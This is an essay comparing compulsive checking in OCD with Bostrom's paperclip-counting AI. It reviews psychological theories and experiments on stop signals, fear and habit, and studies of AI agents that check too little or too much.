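If some people can reasonably want more evidence than others, perhaps the compulsive checker just wants much more. The economist Bryan Caplan proposes a general theory of this kind in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), which builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain choices by preferences (what people want) and constraints (what they are able to have or do). Flu is a constraint because someone with flu cannot walk as far as usual. Caplan argues that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences instead. In a later blog post, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he leaves open whether all of them are.

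Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to tell the two apart. A gun will not make a paralysed man walk, but it may well make an alcoholic put down a drink, in which case the alcoholic was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Caplan adds on Econlib that the response can be instant. The threat "Stop drinking right now or I'll divorce you" might work, whereas nobody can stop being diabetic right now.

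The 2006 article mentions OCD only in passing, but its theory extends easily to checking. Most people are content with good odds that the door is locked, while the compulsive checker wants extremely good odds and makes extra trips to get them. In the door example, higher stakes justified extra checks. On this view, the person at the door is maximising expected utility just as Bostrom's AI is, and we call the person ill because we don't share their preferences.

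The card games give this view some support. Compulsive players wanted more certainty when it was free and settled for less when it had a cost, as people with a strong but ordinary preference would. *Counterfactual processing of economic action-outcome alternatives in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that patients choosing between gambles relied mainly on expected value, even though they reacted more emotionally to the results. Attaallah and colleagues mention a suggestion that extra sampling in OCD is rigid and resists changes in reward, but they cite Chamberlain's study, which found no reliable difference in how many cards patients turned over. So these tasks have not clearly shown that patients are insensitive to cost.

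A preference for certainty is still a poor explanation for compulsive checking. A tenth trip to the door would make sense only if the stakes were enormous, and someone who cared that much would surely fit a second lock or a camera, or pay a neighbour to stand guard, rather than try the same handle again. Repeated checking also tends to make people less certain, so it doesn't satisfy this preference well. Noggle gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch thirty times to prevent a fire. This has little to do with certainty, because the flicking provides no evidence about fires.

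### Urges that people reject

In *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada replies that Caplan's theory depends on a simple picture of the mind in which people always do what they most want, so their actions reveal what they want. Sripada thinks people also have spontaneous urges, which lead to action unless stopped, and a limited ability to stop them.

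Sripada argues that people with OCD can resist any one urge, but they may have dozens or hundreds a day, for months or years. Resisting is unpleasant and uses the mental capacity people need for planning and solving problems. If each of a hundred urges takes a minute of effort to resist, that is an hour and forty minutes of concentration every day. The gun test measures only whether someone can resist one urge for a moment when they have an overwhelming reason to, so it doesn't show whether they can keep resisting for months.

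Sripada also points out that many patients reject their own behaviour and go through demanding treatment to be rid of it. If they wanted above all to keep washing or checking, it would be odd for them to spend months at a clinic learning to stop. Caplan writes that most people with serious mental disorders carry on "with no sign of regret or desire to change", which describes OCD poorly.

Caplan could reply that people express regret to avoid blame, as he thinks alcoholics do. This may explain an apology to a spouse, but people seem unlikely to go through months of difficult treatment just to avoid blame. He could also reply that patients have a "meta-preference", a preference about which preferences to have. Sripada answers that if the wish to check is stronger than the wish to be free of it, it is unclear why patients keep going to the clinic. If the wish to be free of it is stronger, then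 checking is not what they most want.

However, treatment is weaker evidence than Sripada suggests, because most people with OCD in the World Mental Health surveys had received none in the past year. The argument from treatment does not directly apply to these people, although some may have been unable to get it or too ashamed to ask.

In *How Szasz Helps*, Caplan prints a letter that appears to support his view, from a reader who had suffered from obsessive checking and got better after coming to see it as a preference. A commenter asks why anyone who really preferred checking would treat that discovery as a reason to stop. The letter may show only that it helps to believe one can choose, not that the reader had preferred to check.

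### Checking for relief

The preference account works better if the person wants relief instead of certainty. The standard diagnostic wording, quoted in *Individual, Group, and Multifamily Cognitive-Behavioral Treatments* (2004), describes compulsions as attempts to prevent or reduce distress. In *Obsessive-compulsive disorder and behavioral therapy*, Yaniv (2008) turns this idea into a model of "rational OCD", in which the person repeats an action to relieve anxiety and also chooses how intensively to have therapy. Yaniv uses the model to find the best number of repetitions over a lifetime.

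This version is much harder to refute. The person's distress doesn't count against it, because distress is what the person is trying to escape. Seeking treatment doesn't count against it either, because someone can sensibly scratch an itch while looking for a cure. If a tenth trip to the door takes two minutes and ends an hour of misery, it may well be worth making. Even the difficulty of resisting, which Sripada emphasises, could count as another reason to give in.

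But then the value of the check no longer depends on what it might reveal. A person could think the chance of an open door was one in a trillion and still find going back to check worthwhile. Bostrom's AI recounts its paperclips only because the count might be wrong, so Yaniv's model makes the person's checking rational for a reason that the AI doesn't have.

It also leaves open whose aims the checking serves. Someone who hands their wallet to a mugger is also choosing the best available option, but we don't conclude that they want to give their money away. Sripada describes people with OCD as coerced from within, and the comparison seems fair for those who reject their urges. It fits less well for someone who believes that the house will burn down unless they check, and who wants to go back.

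### What a machine could share

A high threshold for evidence is a matter of degree and is not unique to people. Any system that gathers information before acting has to stop somewhere, and a designer can move the stopping point by changing the penalty for looking further or for being wrong. In the card game, Bostrom's AI would be a player for whom turning over another card never becomes more of a burden. It would turn over more cards than the patients, who turned over more than the controls. It would still stop once it had seen 13 of one colour, because it would then have nothing left to learn. With the paperclips, no number of recounts settles the matter in the same way.

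To disown an urge, a person has to be moved to do one thing while judging, by standards they accept as their own, that they should do another. A high threshold for stopping isn't enough to create that conflict. An expected-utility agent has only one ranking of outcomes and acts on it. It can regret a bad result or discover that a check was wasted effort, but it has no second set of aims that would make it wish it could stop.

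## Is the fault in the emotion, in the signal to stop or in habit?

One premise of the argument against comparing compulsive checkers with Bostrom's AI is that people check because of a feeling. Researchers disagree about whether compulsive checking results from an emotion that should have faded, a sense of completion that never comes, or behaviour that is no longer guided by its purpose. What we can learn about a machine from the human case depends on which explanation is right.

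### Fear that outlasts judgement

Taylor's puzzle is how someone can know that the door is locked and still obsess about it. Steglich-Petersen and Varga answer that the irrationality lies in the person's fear. They compare the person to a passenger who judges that flying is safe but is terrified anyway. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite the person's considered judgement. David Adam, the science writer who worries about catching HIV, calls his own fears "ridiculous".

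It isn't obvious why a recalcitrant emotion should be irrational. A stick half in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and that doesn't make them irrational. Steglich-Petersen and Varga take their answer from the philosopher Michael Brady. In Brady's account, fear prepares the body to act, keeps attention on signs of danger and inclines the person to accept that the danger is real. Someone who has already judged that there is no danger wastes effort on these responses, and then uses more effort to resist them.

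This helps explain why compulsions often look like half-measures, such as flicking a light switch instead of calling an electrician. According to Steglich-Petersen and Varga, the person's judgement partly suppresses what the fear inclines them to do. Suppressing it also takes effort, which would explain why many patients describe a tension that builds until they give in. People who compulsively steal or pull out their hair describe much the same tension, usually without any obsession beforehand.

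Noggle, whose example this is, rejected this sort of explanation because phobias produce simple avoidance, whereas compulsions can be very elaborate. Steglich-Petersen and Varga reply that a fear can have an elaborate object. If someone is afraid that the house will burn down unless they flick the switch thirty times, it makes sense that the fear moves them to do so. That seems right, although it doesn't explain why the fear has such strange content.

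A bigger gap in the account is that Steglich-Petersen and Varga can explain what is irrational about a tenth trip back to check, but not why the ninth failed to get rid of the fear. A fear can conflict with a person's judgement and still disappear after one check. Plenty of people feel a pang of worry at the car, go back once, feel slightly silly and drive off.

### Anxiety about being wrong

Anxiety can also be useful in inquiry. Vazard's *Epistemic Anxiety, Adaptive Cognition, and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* builds on the philosopher Jennifer Nagel's idea of "epistemic anxiety", the need for more evidence and more careful thought when a lot depends on being right. A farmer in a drought, for example, feels this need about tomorrow's rain more than most people do. Nobody has time to work out how much thought each question deserves, so an emotion that picks out the important ones is useful.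 Vazard hypothesizes that in OCD this emotion responds to harmless questions as if a great deal depended on them.

In the door example, this amounts to exaggerating L, the loss from leaving the door open. Exaggerating L has little effect on the number of checks. The anxiety would have to multiply L by more than ten million to justify a tenth trip.

Vazard (2019), in *(Un)reasonable doubt as affective experience*, also concludes that anxiety is not enough, but for a different reason, because a greater tendency to anxiety would not explain why good evidence repeatedly fails to convince people with OCD. The paper therefore adds an overactive feeling of uncertainty, based on Cochrane and Heaton's proposal about an internal error signal. Anxiety makes the question seem important, and the feeling of uncertainty makes the answer seem unsafe. In the arithmetic of the door, the feeling of uncertainty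 would keep p high after each clear check, as distrust of memory did.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa had suggested instead that a feeling is missing. Remembering that you locked the door normally brings a feeling of certainty, but in OCD the memory may come without it. De Sousa compares this to Capgras syndrome, in which people see someone who looks exactly like their spouse, feel none of the usual familiarity and conclude that the person is an impostor.

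Vazard prefers to explain the doubt by an overactive feeling rather than by missing certainty. Missing certainty, Vazard argues, would produce only mild wondering, whereas patients seem to be struck by doubt at particular moments, such as when they lock the door. This evidence is rather thin, because if locking the door normally produces a feeling of certainty, a person would also notice its absence at that moment.

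### A task with no natural end

The most developed theory of a missing feeling comes from the psychologists Henry Szechtman and Erik Woody. In *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder as a Disturbance of Security Motivation* (2004), they propose that people have a motivational system for dealing with possible dangers, much as hunger deals with the need for food. In a later review, *Adaptation to Potential Threat* (Woody and Szechtman, 2011), they argue that this system evolved to manage dangers that are improbable and uncertain but grave. Weak signs of danger are enough to switch it on. It then makes the person or animal wary for some time and motivates precautions such as looking around, checking or washing.

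Precaution has no obvious end point, unlike eating, which ends hunger by filling the stomach. An animal that looks for a predator and sees nothing may have missed it. When a precaution works, nothing happens, so Woody and Szechtman (2013), in *A biological security motivation system for potential threats*, call its success a "non-event". They infer that the brain itself must produce the signal to stop. On their theory, carrying out the precaution normally generates a feeling of knowing, which shuts down the motive to take precautions. They call this feeling "yedasentience", from the Hebrew for knowing and the Latin for feeling.

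A stop signal is an internal signal that ends a motivated activity, and people feel it as a sense of completion. Szechtman and Woody think that in OCD this signal is absent or too weak, so the motive persists even after the person washes or checks.

Szechtman and Woody are a little too quick to infer from the nature of the task that the brain uses a stop signal. Looking for a predator and not finding one is evidence that there isn't one, just as a clear check of the door was good evidence that it was locked, though no amount of looking can reduce the doubt to zero. An animal that kept looking until it had ruled out all danger would starve, but one that weighed the remaining danger against the time lost from feeding could stop without any special feeling. The brain might still use a stop signal, but Szechtman and Woody need evidence that it does.

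Some of the evidence comes from patients' own accounts. The psychologist Graham Reed asked people with OCD about their compulsions and found that only a tiny minority described a force that made them act. Most described being unable to stop, and one said, "I can't convince myself that I've finished". These accounts fit the theory, but they also suggest that some patients were unsure they had finished.

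The theory also makes a testable prediction. If people with OCD are simply too fearful, a hint of danger should alarm them more than it alarms others. If their stop signal is faulty, they should be about as alarmed as anyone else at first, but taking a precaution should calm them less.

### Washing without satisfaction

In *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005) tested the idea by using hypnosis to try to take the feeling away from healthy people. Of the 149 volunteers, 91 were highly responsive to hypnosis and 58 hardly responded to it. Under hypnosis, some imagined touching something disgusting, such as vomit or dirty toilet water, while others imagined something relaxing, such as reading a book. The experimenter then told some that washing their hands would bring little or no satisfaction, and the rest that it would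 feel as satisfying as usual. All of them washed for as long as they wanted.

The suggestion to feel no satisfaction lengthened washing by about 20 seconds among highly hypnotisable volunteers who had imagined contamination. It made almost no difference to volunteers who had imagined relaxing, or to those who responded poorly to hypnosis.

These figures leave out three people who washed for much longer. The experimenter stopped two of them after about five minutes, and the third washed for 253 seconds. Nobody else in the study washed for more than 72 seconds. All three had imagined contamination and had been told that washing would not satisfy them. Their long washing seems to fit the theory, but one of them was a poor hypnotic subject, on whom the suggestion was not supposed to work.

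Telling people that washing won't satisfy them may also sound like a hint to wash for longer. The poor hypnotic subjects heard the same hint and mostly ignored it, as did the good subjects who had imagined relaxing, so the hint is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the good subjects also felt more disgusted by what they imagined, which may have made them more willing to follow the hint.

Nearly everyone stopped washing on their own despite the suggestion. The good subjects reported less satisfaction than usual but still stopped within 72 seconds, perhaps because they were bored or knew their hands had never been dirty. So in healthy people, a missing sense of completion seems to prolong washing without making it endless.

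### A thirty-second wash

In *When Too Much Is Not Enough*, Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012) tested the prediction about patients directly. They recruited 57 people whose main compulsion was washing and 57 controls with no known mental disorder. Each person spent two minutes moving one hand around in a bin of clean polystyrene beads, clean dry nappies or wet nappies. They then washed for up to thirty seconds, and later for as long as they liked.

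At each stage the researchers measured how much participants' heart rate varied with their breathing. This variation shrinks when people become wary, so the researchers took a larger drop to mean a more active security system. They also asked participants how contaminated they felt and how satisfied they were with the washing.

The nappies alarmed both groups much more than the beads did, and the groups did not differ significantly in how alarmed they were or how contaminated they felt. But the thirty-second wash calmed the patients less than it calmed the controls. The patients took much longer over the free wash. After it, the difference in heart measurements was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the patients were still less satisfied than the controls.

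This is much what the theory predicts, and it counts against the idea that people who wash compulsively simply find dirt more alarming than others do. But only 12 of the 57 patients were taking no medication, and drugs might have weakened the initial reaction in the rest. Hinds and colleagues tested for effects of medication and found none, but with groups that small they could have missed some.

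The other reason is that a stricter standard of cleanliness could produce the same pattern. Someone who believes that it takes two minutes to remove germs should still be worried after thirty seconds. Their stop signal might work perfectly but come only after a longer wash. A stricter standard does not so easily explain why the patients were less satisfied after washing for as long as they liked, unless they gave up before meeting it.

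Hinds and colleagues had not expected the patients' bodies to calm down while their satisfaction stayed low. They suggest that the stop signal has an immediate part and a delayed part, like the signals that end a meal. A stomach full of water suppresses hunger for a while, but hunger soon returns because no nutrients follow. Similarly, a patient who washes for long enough may calm down for the moment but still be easily alarmed again. This could explain why a person gets as far as the car before turning back, but the experiment did not test that idea.

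### Testing people who check

A second experiment in the same paper included 13 patients whose main compulsion was checking and 15 controls. All put a hand in the wet nappies and then washed. Washing calmed the checkers about as well as it calmed the controls, and the two groups' satisfaction did not differ reliably either.

Hinds and colleagues conclude that the stopping problem is specific to the kind of danger a patient worries about. Their result is only weak evidence against a general inability to feel that anything is finished, because a moderate difference could easily be missed in a group of 13. Nobody in the study checked anything, so the result doesn't show that checkers have trouble stopping when they check.

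The same group filled this gap three years later with *In the Wake of a Possible Mistake* (Hinds, Woody and colleagues, 2015). Participants sorted coloured pills into a weekly box, believing they were testing a new way to prevent medication errors. Afterwards the experimenter told them that the method was meant for people with cancer, that children were especially vulnerable to wrong doses, and that earlier testers had made dangerous mistakes while believing they had made none. Participants then rated their confidence that they had sorted the pills correctly.

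The researchers first tried this on 88 people without OCD. Some sorted pills and heard about danger, while others sorted sweets and heard nothing about it. Remembering the pills alarmed people much more than remembering the sweets. Checking the pills against a correct example for ninety seconds calmed people, but sitting still for the same time did not.

Checkers, washers and people without OCD did not differ significantly in their initial alarm. But the checkers did not calm down after a period of checking that was more than enough to calm the controls. The patient groups were modest in size, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, this is the most direct evidence that checking fails to switch off the motive to check.

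It is less clear that these checkers knew all was well. Their confidence was one of the measures of whether the motive had switched off, and the results for it closely matched those from the washing study. So they may have been less sure than other people, even with a correct example to compare the pills with. If so, they are closer to the patients with low confidence in Biria's picture test than to Vaghi's players, who took in the evidence but made little use of it. A theory about a missing feeling of knowing was likely to make these two cases hard to tell apart, because a person without the feeling may have trouble saying whether they know.

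The pill experiment also can't show that the act of checking itself ends the motive in healthy people, because they also learned from it that the pills were in the right places. *The psychology of potential threat* (2010) has better evidence. In its experiments, healthy people who had touched dirty nappies calmed down after washing, but clear information that there was no real threat did little to calm them.

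### Can one fault explain all of it?

Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005), in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, doubt that a single faulty mechanism could explain a disorder as varied as OCD. They also argue that OCD is a problem of starting, in which obsessions set off compulsions. In *Motivation, Time Course, and Heterogeneity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Woody and Szechtman (2005) reply that the same kind of fault can have different effects, just as a broken arm and a broken leg cause different disabilities. They concede that their theory doesn't fit everything called OCD. It applies most clearly to checking and poorly to, for instance, a tune that someone can't get out of their head.

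The reply describes a case that is difficult for both sides. A man checked some equipment carefully and left, then went back three times to check it again, first on foot, then by bus and finally by taxi. If he was uneasy all evening, this was one long episode that he couldn't end. If he forgot about the equipment between trips and something reminded him each time, his problem was that he kept starting new episodes. We can't tell which from the number of trips, and most evidence about compulsions comes from questionnaires and interviews that don't record what happens between checks.

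Films of people at home show what they do after a task is complete. Zor, Szechtman and colleagues (2011), in *Manifestation of Incompleteness in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, filmed 39 rituals by 30 patients, such as locking a door or brushing teeth, and asked a healthy person to do each task for comparison. They counted an act as functional if both people did it, and treated the task as complete after the last functional act. One patient took 63 acts to park a car, compared with 10 for the healthy person.

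Of the 39 rituals, 30 continued after the task was over, compared with 16 of the 39 control performances. The extra stretch had a median of 12 acts in patients and 2 in controls. Zor and colleagues see this as support for a missing stop signal, because people who were merely too careful should repeat the useful acts, and most of the extra acts were useless.

But a missing stop signal doesn't explain the useless acts very well either. It could explain why someone keeps brushing their teeth, but less easily why they would spit at the mirror, as one patient did. Many useless acts also came before the end of the task, particularly in the rituals that stopped on time.

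According to Woody and Szechtman, the motive to check fades by itself if the person does nothing, and OCD takes away the ability to end it sooner by acting. Their theory therefore doesn't imply that anyone will check forever. Bostrom's AI is worse off in this respect, because its reason to recount the paperclips doesn't fade while it waits.

### Habit

Perhaps no feeling causes the checking. In psychology, a habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the result, as when someone on holiday reaches for the light switch where it would be at home. To test for habits, researchers train people to do something for a result, then make the result worthless and see whether they carry on, a method called outcome devaluation.

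In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), the psychologist Claire Gillan and colleagues tested 25 patients and 25 controls for avoidance habits. Participants learned to press pedals to avoid electric shocks, and the researchers later disconnected one source of shocks, which made pressing to avoid it pointless. Both groups could hold back the pointless presses after a little training, but after a lot of training the patients made more of them than the controls did. Yet the patients did not expect shocks more than the controls did, and skin measurements showed no greater arousal.

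This looks very like someone who knows the door is locked and tries the handle anyway. It also seems to separate the behaviour from fear. It doesn't rule out a role for other feelings, because the pointless presses went together with an urge to press, but that urge might be what a habit feels like.

If these presses are habits, longer training should produce more of them in healthy people too, as it does in rats. Sanne de Wit and colleagues did not find this effect in the five experiments of *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), two of which used versions of the avoidance task. People who had trained longer were no worse at stopping when the result lost its value.

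So the patients' pointless presses may not be evidence of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that compulsive people have weak goal-directed control, so they are less able to act on what they know about the results of their actions. Zor and colleagues interpret an earlier experiment similarly, in which patients were prone to "slips of action", continuing to respond for rewards that no longer counted.

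Either version could explain why someone tries the door handle once more on the way out, but neither explains the man with the equipment nearly as well. He went back on foot, by bus and by taxi, and someone who finds new ways to reach the same place is pursuing a goal. Weak control might explain why he couldn't put the goal aside, but not why he still had it after checking.

Fear, a missing stop signal and weak control could all contribute to the disorder in one person. For checking, the evidence seems strongest for a problem with stopping, because the pill experiment used real checking and measured its effect on the motive. However, most of that evidence comes from the group that proposed the theory, so an independent test with more patients would be very useful.

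### What follows if the stop signal is at fault

If anxiety drives the checking, people differ from an AI that feels none. But if Szechtman and Woody are right, people keep checking because they lack a feeling, and a machine without feelings lacks it too.

Their theory also suggests that an agent designed to make sure nothing has gone wrong needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on completing this goal. Every observation leaves some residual doubt, so an agent that stopped only when the goal was complete would never stop. In people, the signal that comes from having taken a precaution may provide another way to stop. Bostrom's AI has the same kind of goal but no such signal.

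Someone could work out the point about design without ever having heard of OCD. OCD would add a real case, in which people who have many other aims, and often good evidence that all is well, still can't stop checking. If the fault turns out to be excess anxiety or weak goal-directed control, OCD will no longer support the point about design, although the point could still be true.

A defender of the objection can reply that nothing in the AI is broken, because nobody ever gave it a stop signal that could fail. The difference between a broken signal and a missing one matters more to a doctor, who wants to restore something that used to work or that works in other people, than to a designer, who has to provide a way of stopping in either case.

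A better reply is that the drawbacks of further checking may be enough to make an agent stop. The expected-utility agent at the door had no stop signal, but it left after two checks because a third wasn't worth the trip. Such an agent needs no separate means of stopping as long as checking uses up enough of something it values.

This reply seems correct, and it narrows the lesson considerably. An agent with a goal that no observation can complete needs either a stop signal or drawbacks that count against continuing, and Bostrom's AI has neither. Drawbacks don't stop everyone with OCD, since the person who is late for work keeps checking anyway. But that may be because the human motive to take precautions, once active, isn't very sensitive to drawbacks. In an expected-utility agent, they affect the choice by definition.

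A stop signal that comes from having acted can end the motive to act even when the action did no good. Woody and Szechtman give the example of inspecting every airline passenger's shoes after someone tries to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb. The inspections may calm the public and the officials who ordered them, while the next attacker tries something else. A machine with such a signal might likewise stop checking while a mistake remained.

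## Can a machine without feelings check compulsively?

One premise of the argument against comparing compulsive checkers with Bostrom's AI is that no feeling drives an expected-utility agent to check. A defender might add that OCD is a disorder of feeling, so nothing in a machine could correspond to it. That depends on what would count as a machine counterpart to OCD.

A machine might behave like a compulsive checker, and keep checking when it already has good evidence of success. It might also share the computation, so that the process that keeps it checking works in much the same way as the person's. Or it might feel what the person feels. Similar behaviour is easy to produce. Anyone can write a program that tests the same lock ten thousand times, but nobody would learn much about OCD from it. A similar computation would be far more useful to a designer or a psychiatrist, even if the machine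 felt nothing.

The available evidence comes from machines trained with rewards or on large amounts of text. Such a machine may fall well short of the ideal expected-utility agent, so it can have faults that the ideal agent can't have.

### Paying an agent to check

Prasad's programs learned by trial and error to reach a goal in small grid worlds, some of which contained lava. Prasad tried several ways to make them return repeatedly to a checkpoint, as a simple model of compulsive checking.

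Penalising the program for low certainty reduced its checking. This is weak evidence against the idea that people check because they want to be certain, since "certainty" here meant how strongly the program favoured one of its three possible moves (turn left, turn right or go forward). The program could avoid the penalty by strongly favouring one move, and it had no doubts about a finished task to resolve.

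A small fixed bonus for each return to the checkpoint had no effect on the programs, while a large one made them go back again and again without ever reaching the goal. Prasad got intermediate amounts of checking only by halving the bonus at each visit.

The arithmetic resembles that of the door. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and each return to the checkpoint delays it by eight steps. The programs discounted rewards by 1% per step, so each return loses them about 0.08. A fixed bonus makes every return worthwhile if it is larger than that and none worthwhile if it is smaller. A bonus that halves with each return is worth collecting only until it falls below about 0.08.

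| Bonus before halving | First three payments | Returns worth making in the example | Checking rate Prasad measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 | 2 | 0.29 |

The eight-step detour is invented, but it gives roughly the pattern Prasad found in a grid with a gap in a wall of lava. The highest rate in any grid was 0.36. In the lava grid, a program rewarded for novelty had a rate of 0.14 with no bonus for checking, so the measure may partly reflect wandering.

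In the door example, each check was worth less than the last because less doubt remained. In Prasad's grids, the reward fell because Prasad had set it to fall. Returning gave the program no information about whether a task was complete, so these programs weren't checking in the ordinary sense.

Prasad bases the halving on a theory that checking gives people less reassurance each time. But a person who grows less confident with repeated checking has another reason to check, while a program that earns less from each further check has a reason to stop.

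The program was also not acting against its own judgement. It was like a night guard who is paid for trying each door handle. The guard may try them all even when sure that the doors are locked, and nobody would call this a compulsion. Prasad wanted the program to reach the goal but also rewarded it for doing something else, so any conflict was between Prasad's aims and the program's behaviour. When someone disowns an urge to check, the conflict is within that person.

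The bonus somewhat resembles relief. Prasad's program, like the person in Yaniv's model of "rational OCD", repeated its checks for a reward other than information. The program could therefore model checking done for relief, but not the distress that makes relief worth having.

When Prasad removed the bonus and continued the training, the checking rate fell to zero, compared with 0.23 in programs that kept the bonus. This seems unlike the behavior of Gillan's patients, who kept pressing a pedal after the researchers had disconnected the shocks. But because training continued, Prasad's programs could learn that returning no longer earned a bonus. A test for habit normally doesn't allow such learning, so the result doesn't show that the checking had never become habitual.

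### Answering while still in doubt

A machine can also act against what it has just stated. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models that work with both images and text. The models had to gather evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. If the model lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, it should write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and lift another cup.

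The models wrote a line like this before every action. The simulator contained the rules of most of the games, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each answer given the evidence the model had received. They counted the evidence as sufficient once one answer had a probability of at least 0.95. They could not calculate this for a set of simulated kitchen tasks, so there they used a list of facts the model had to find out.

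Before any extra training, the models often answered too early, although they had instructions to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, they answered on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own line still listed several answers.

This is a confidence-action gap, but in the opposite direction from compulsive checking. Someone who is sure the door is locked and goes back anyway checks more than their reported doubt warrants, whereas these models checked less than theirs warranted. Asking them to reconsider hardly helped with the cups and similar tabletop tasks. When the testing software rejected a first answer and asked the model to check its evidence, the model kept looking in only 2 to 17% of cases and otherwise repeated its answer.

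A written line is an imperfect measure of what a model believes, and writing it also affected performance, raising accuracy by about four percentage points on average. Still, the researchers needed only the line and the next action to find a mismatch, just as Vaghi and colleagues needed only a rating and a movement of the bucket. One can check whether a model's actions fit what it has written without settling whether it feels sure or unsure.

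An ideal expected-utility agent can't have this gap, because its probabilities help determine what it does. If it had the same probabilities as a model that named two cups and then guessed, it would guess only if lifting another cup wasn't worth the delay. In the trained model, the line naming the cups and the action are separate outputs that can be inconsistent, and training can make them more consistent.

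Sin and colleagues did this by rewarding actions that fitted the calculated probabilities. With two cups left, lifting either scored about 0 and naming either scored −7.42, even if the model named the right cup. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote in its line, though training could change the line as well as the action. After training, when the evidence was insufficient and the models still named several possible answers, they answered on only 0.1 to 2.2% of turns. They were on average about 17 percentage points more accurate than the original models without the line.

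### Looking again at an answer it has already named

The trained models sometimes kept looking after they had narrowed the possibilities to one. On the tabletop tasks, they answered on about 79% of the turns when their line named a single answer and took another step on the rest. One model usually used that step to test its answer. In the cups task, it lifted the cup it had named in 46 of 48 such steps. In a task with buttons and lamps, it pressed the last button in 177 of 198, although it had already inferred which lamp that button controlled.

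These extra steps are the study's closest parallel to going back to check the door again, but they look more like double-checking than compulsion. Training penalised a premature answer heavily and an unnecessary step only slightly, so another look was a sensible precaution. The model also answered on the next turn in 88% of cases.

The precaution didn't work very well. When the line named a wrong answer, the next line named the same wrong answer in 66% of cases. The trained models often misread images, and a model that misreads one may well misread the next, which is a common-cause error. When their line named only one answer, the models were also about as likely to answer with insufficient evidence as with sufficient evidence, so whether they looked again depended little on whether they had a good reason to.

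A variant of the training, which the researchers call on-policy, produced a more hesitant agent.

| Same model, two kinds of training | Main version | On-policy variant |
|---|---|---|
| Names the same answer after an extra step | 74% | 61% |
| Answers on the turn after an extra step | 88% | 71% |
| Still names several answers when the evidence is sufficient (tabletop tasks) | 46% | 62% |
| Answers on those turns | 37% | 9% |
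| Episodes that end without an answer (all the training games) | 18% | about 50% |

The hesitant variant was less accurate on all three sets of tasks, so its extra caution was not an advantage overall. On most of the tabletop turns where the evidence was sufficient, it still named several answers, so it did not seem to be searching on after reaching the right one. Its behaviour mostly fitted its stated doubt, which makes it more like the patients with low confidence in Biria's picture test than like someone who ignores their own confidence.

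Another failure looked more like pointless searching. After the main training, one model left 81 Minesweeper games unanswered, and in 44 of them its last ten turns added no evidence. Guessing would have been better, since an unanswered game earned nothing. The model had rarely found enough evidence to settle the answer, so its doubt was reasonable, but it failed to detect that further steps weren't reducing that doubt.

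Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before answering, also re-check answers that are already right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a simple classifier that can use a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer reached partway through is correct. The model often keeps re-checking correct answers even when the classifier has high confidence in them. Stopping it at that point can save computation with little or no loss of accuracy, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also emphasises. However, the classifier may partly be recognising easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, after accounting for difficulty, internal activity early in the reasoning adds little to predictions across different questions, but still helps separate right from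 wrong answers to the same question. Even if a researcher can extract this information, the model may not be able to use it to decide when to stop.

In a rarer case, a model's output conflicts with its own conclusion. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of observations by the AI company Anthropic, describes one of the company's Claude models repeatedly writing "81.0 mW" after working out that the answer was 405 or 810. Its output included complaints that it kept writing the wrong number. This happens in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and the model usually recovers.

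The complaint sounds like it came from someone with an unwanted urge, but the model may only have produced what a person would write in that situation, as language models learn to do. The model also wasn't checking anything, but the example is still useful because a single system reached one conclusion and repeatedly acted on another.

### What would make a machine a model of OCD?

Calling a program's behaviour "OCD" doesn't show that it has anything in common with the disorder. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose three criteria for deciding whether a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process.

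The *cause* criterion requires evidence that something in the machine's history changed it. The best comparison is with an identical copy that didn't go through that history. Researchers should also establish whether the change affects what the machine can do or what it tends to do, and whether it outlasts the conversation or training that produced it.

The *alternatives* criterion requires ruling out explanations that involve no process shared with people. For a language model, the most important of these explanations is that it has read about how people respond. In an earlier experiment by another group, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked other language models to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and three models from other developers predicted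 both the rise and the fall. GPT-4's answers therefore can't show whether it had something like anxiety or was continuing a familiar story.

A prediction like this is possible only when researchers induce the state with text. If they train it into a model, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", a copy of the model that reads about the training instead of going through it. If the told copy changes in the same way, a description was enough to produce the change.

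*Correspondence* is the hardest criterion to meet, because the results have to fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with animals that fail to escape electric shocks after earlier shocks they couldn't control. On one theory, the animals have learned that nothing they do matters. On another, passivity is the default, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predict the same behaviour in ordinary experiments. Researchers distinguished between them by silencing part of the brain in rats that could end their shocks. These rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicts.

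Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies, and none met all three. Eleven fully met the cause criterion. No study of a machine trained on text ruled out that it was extrapolating from that text. Three studies compared rival psychiatric theories, but none did so conclusively.

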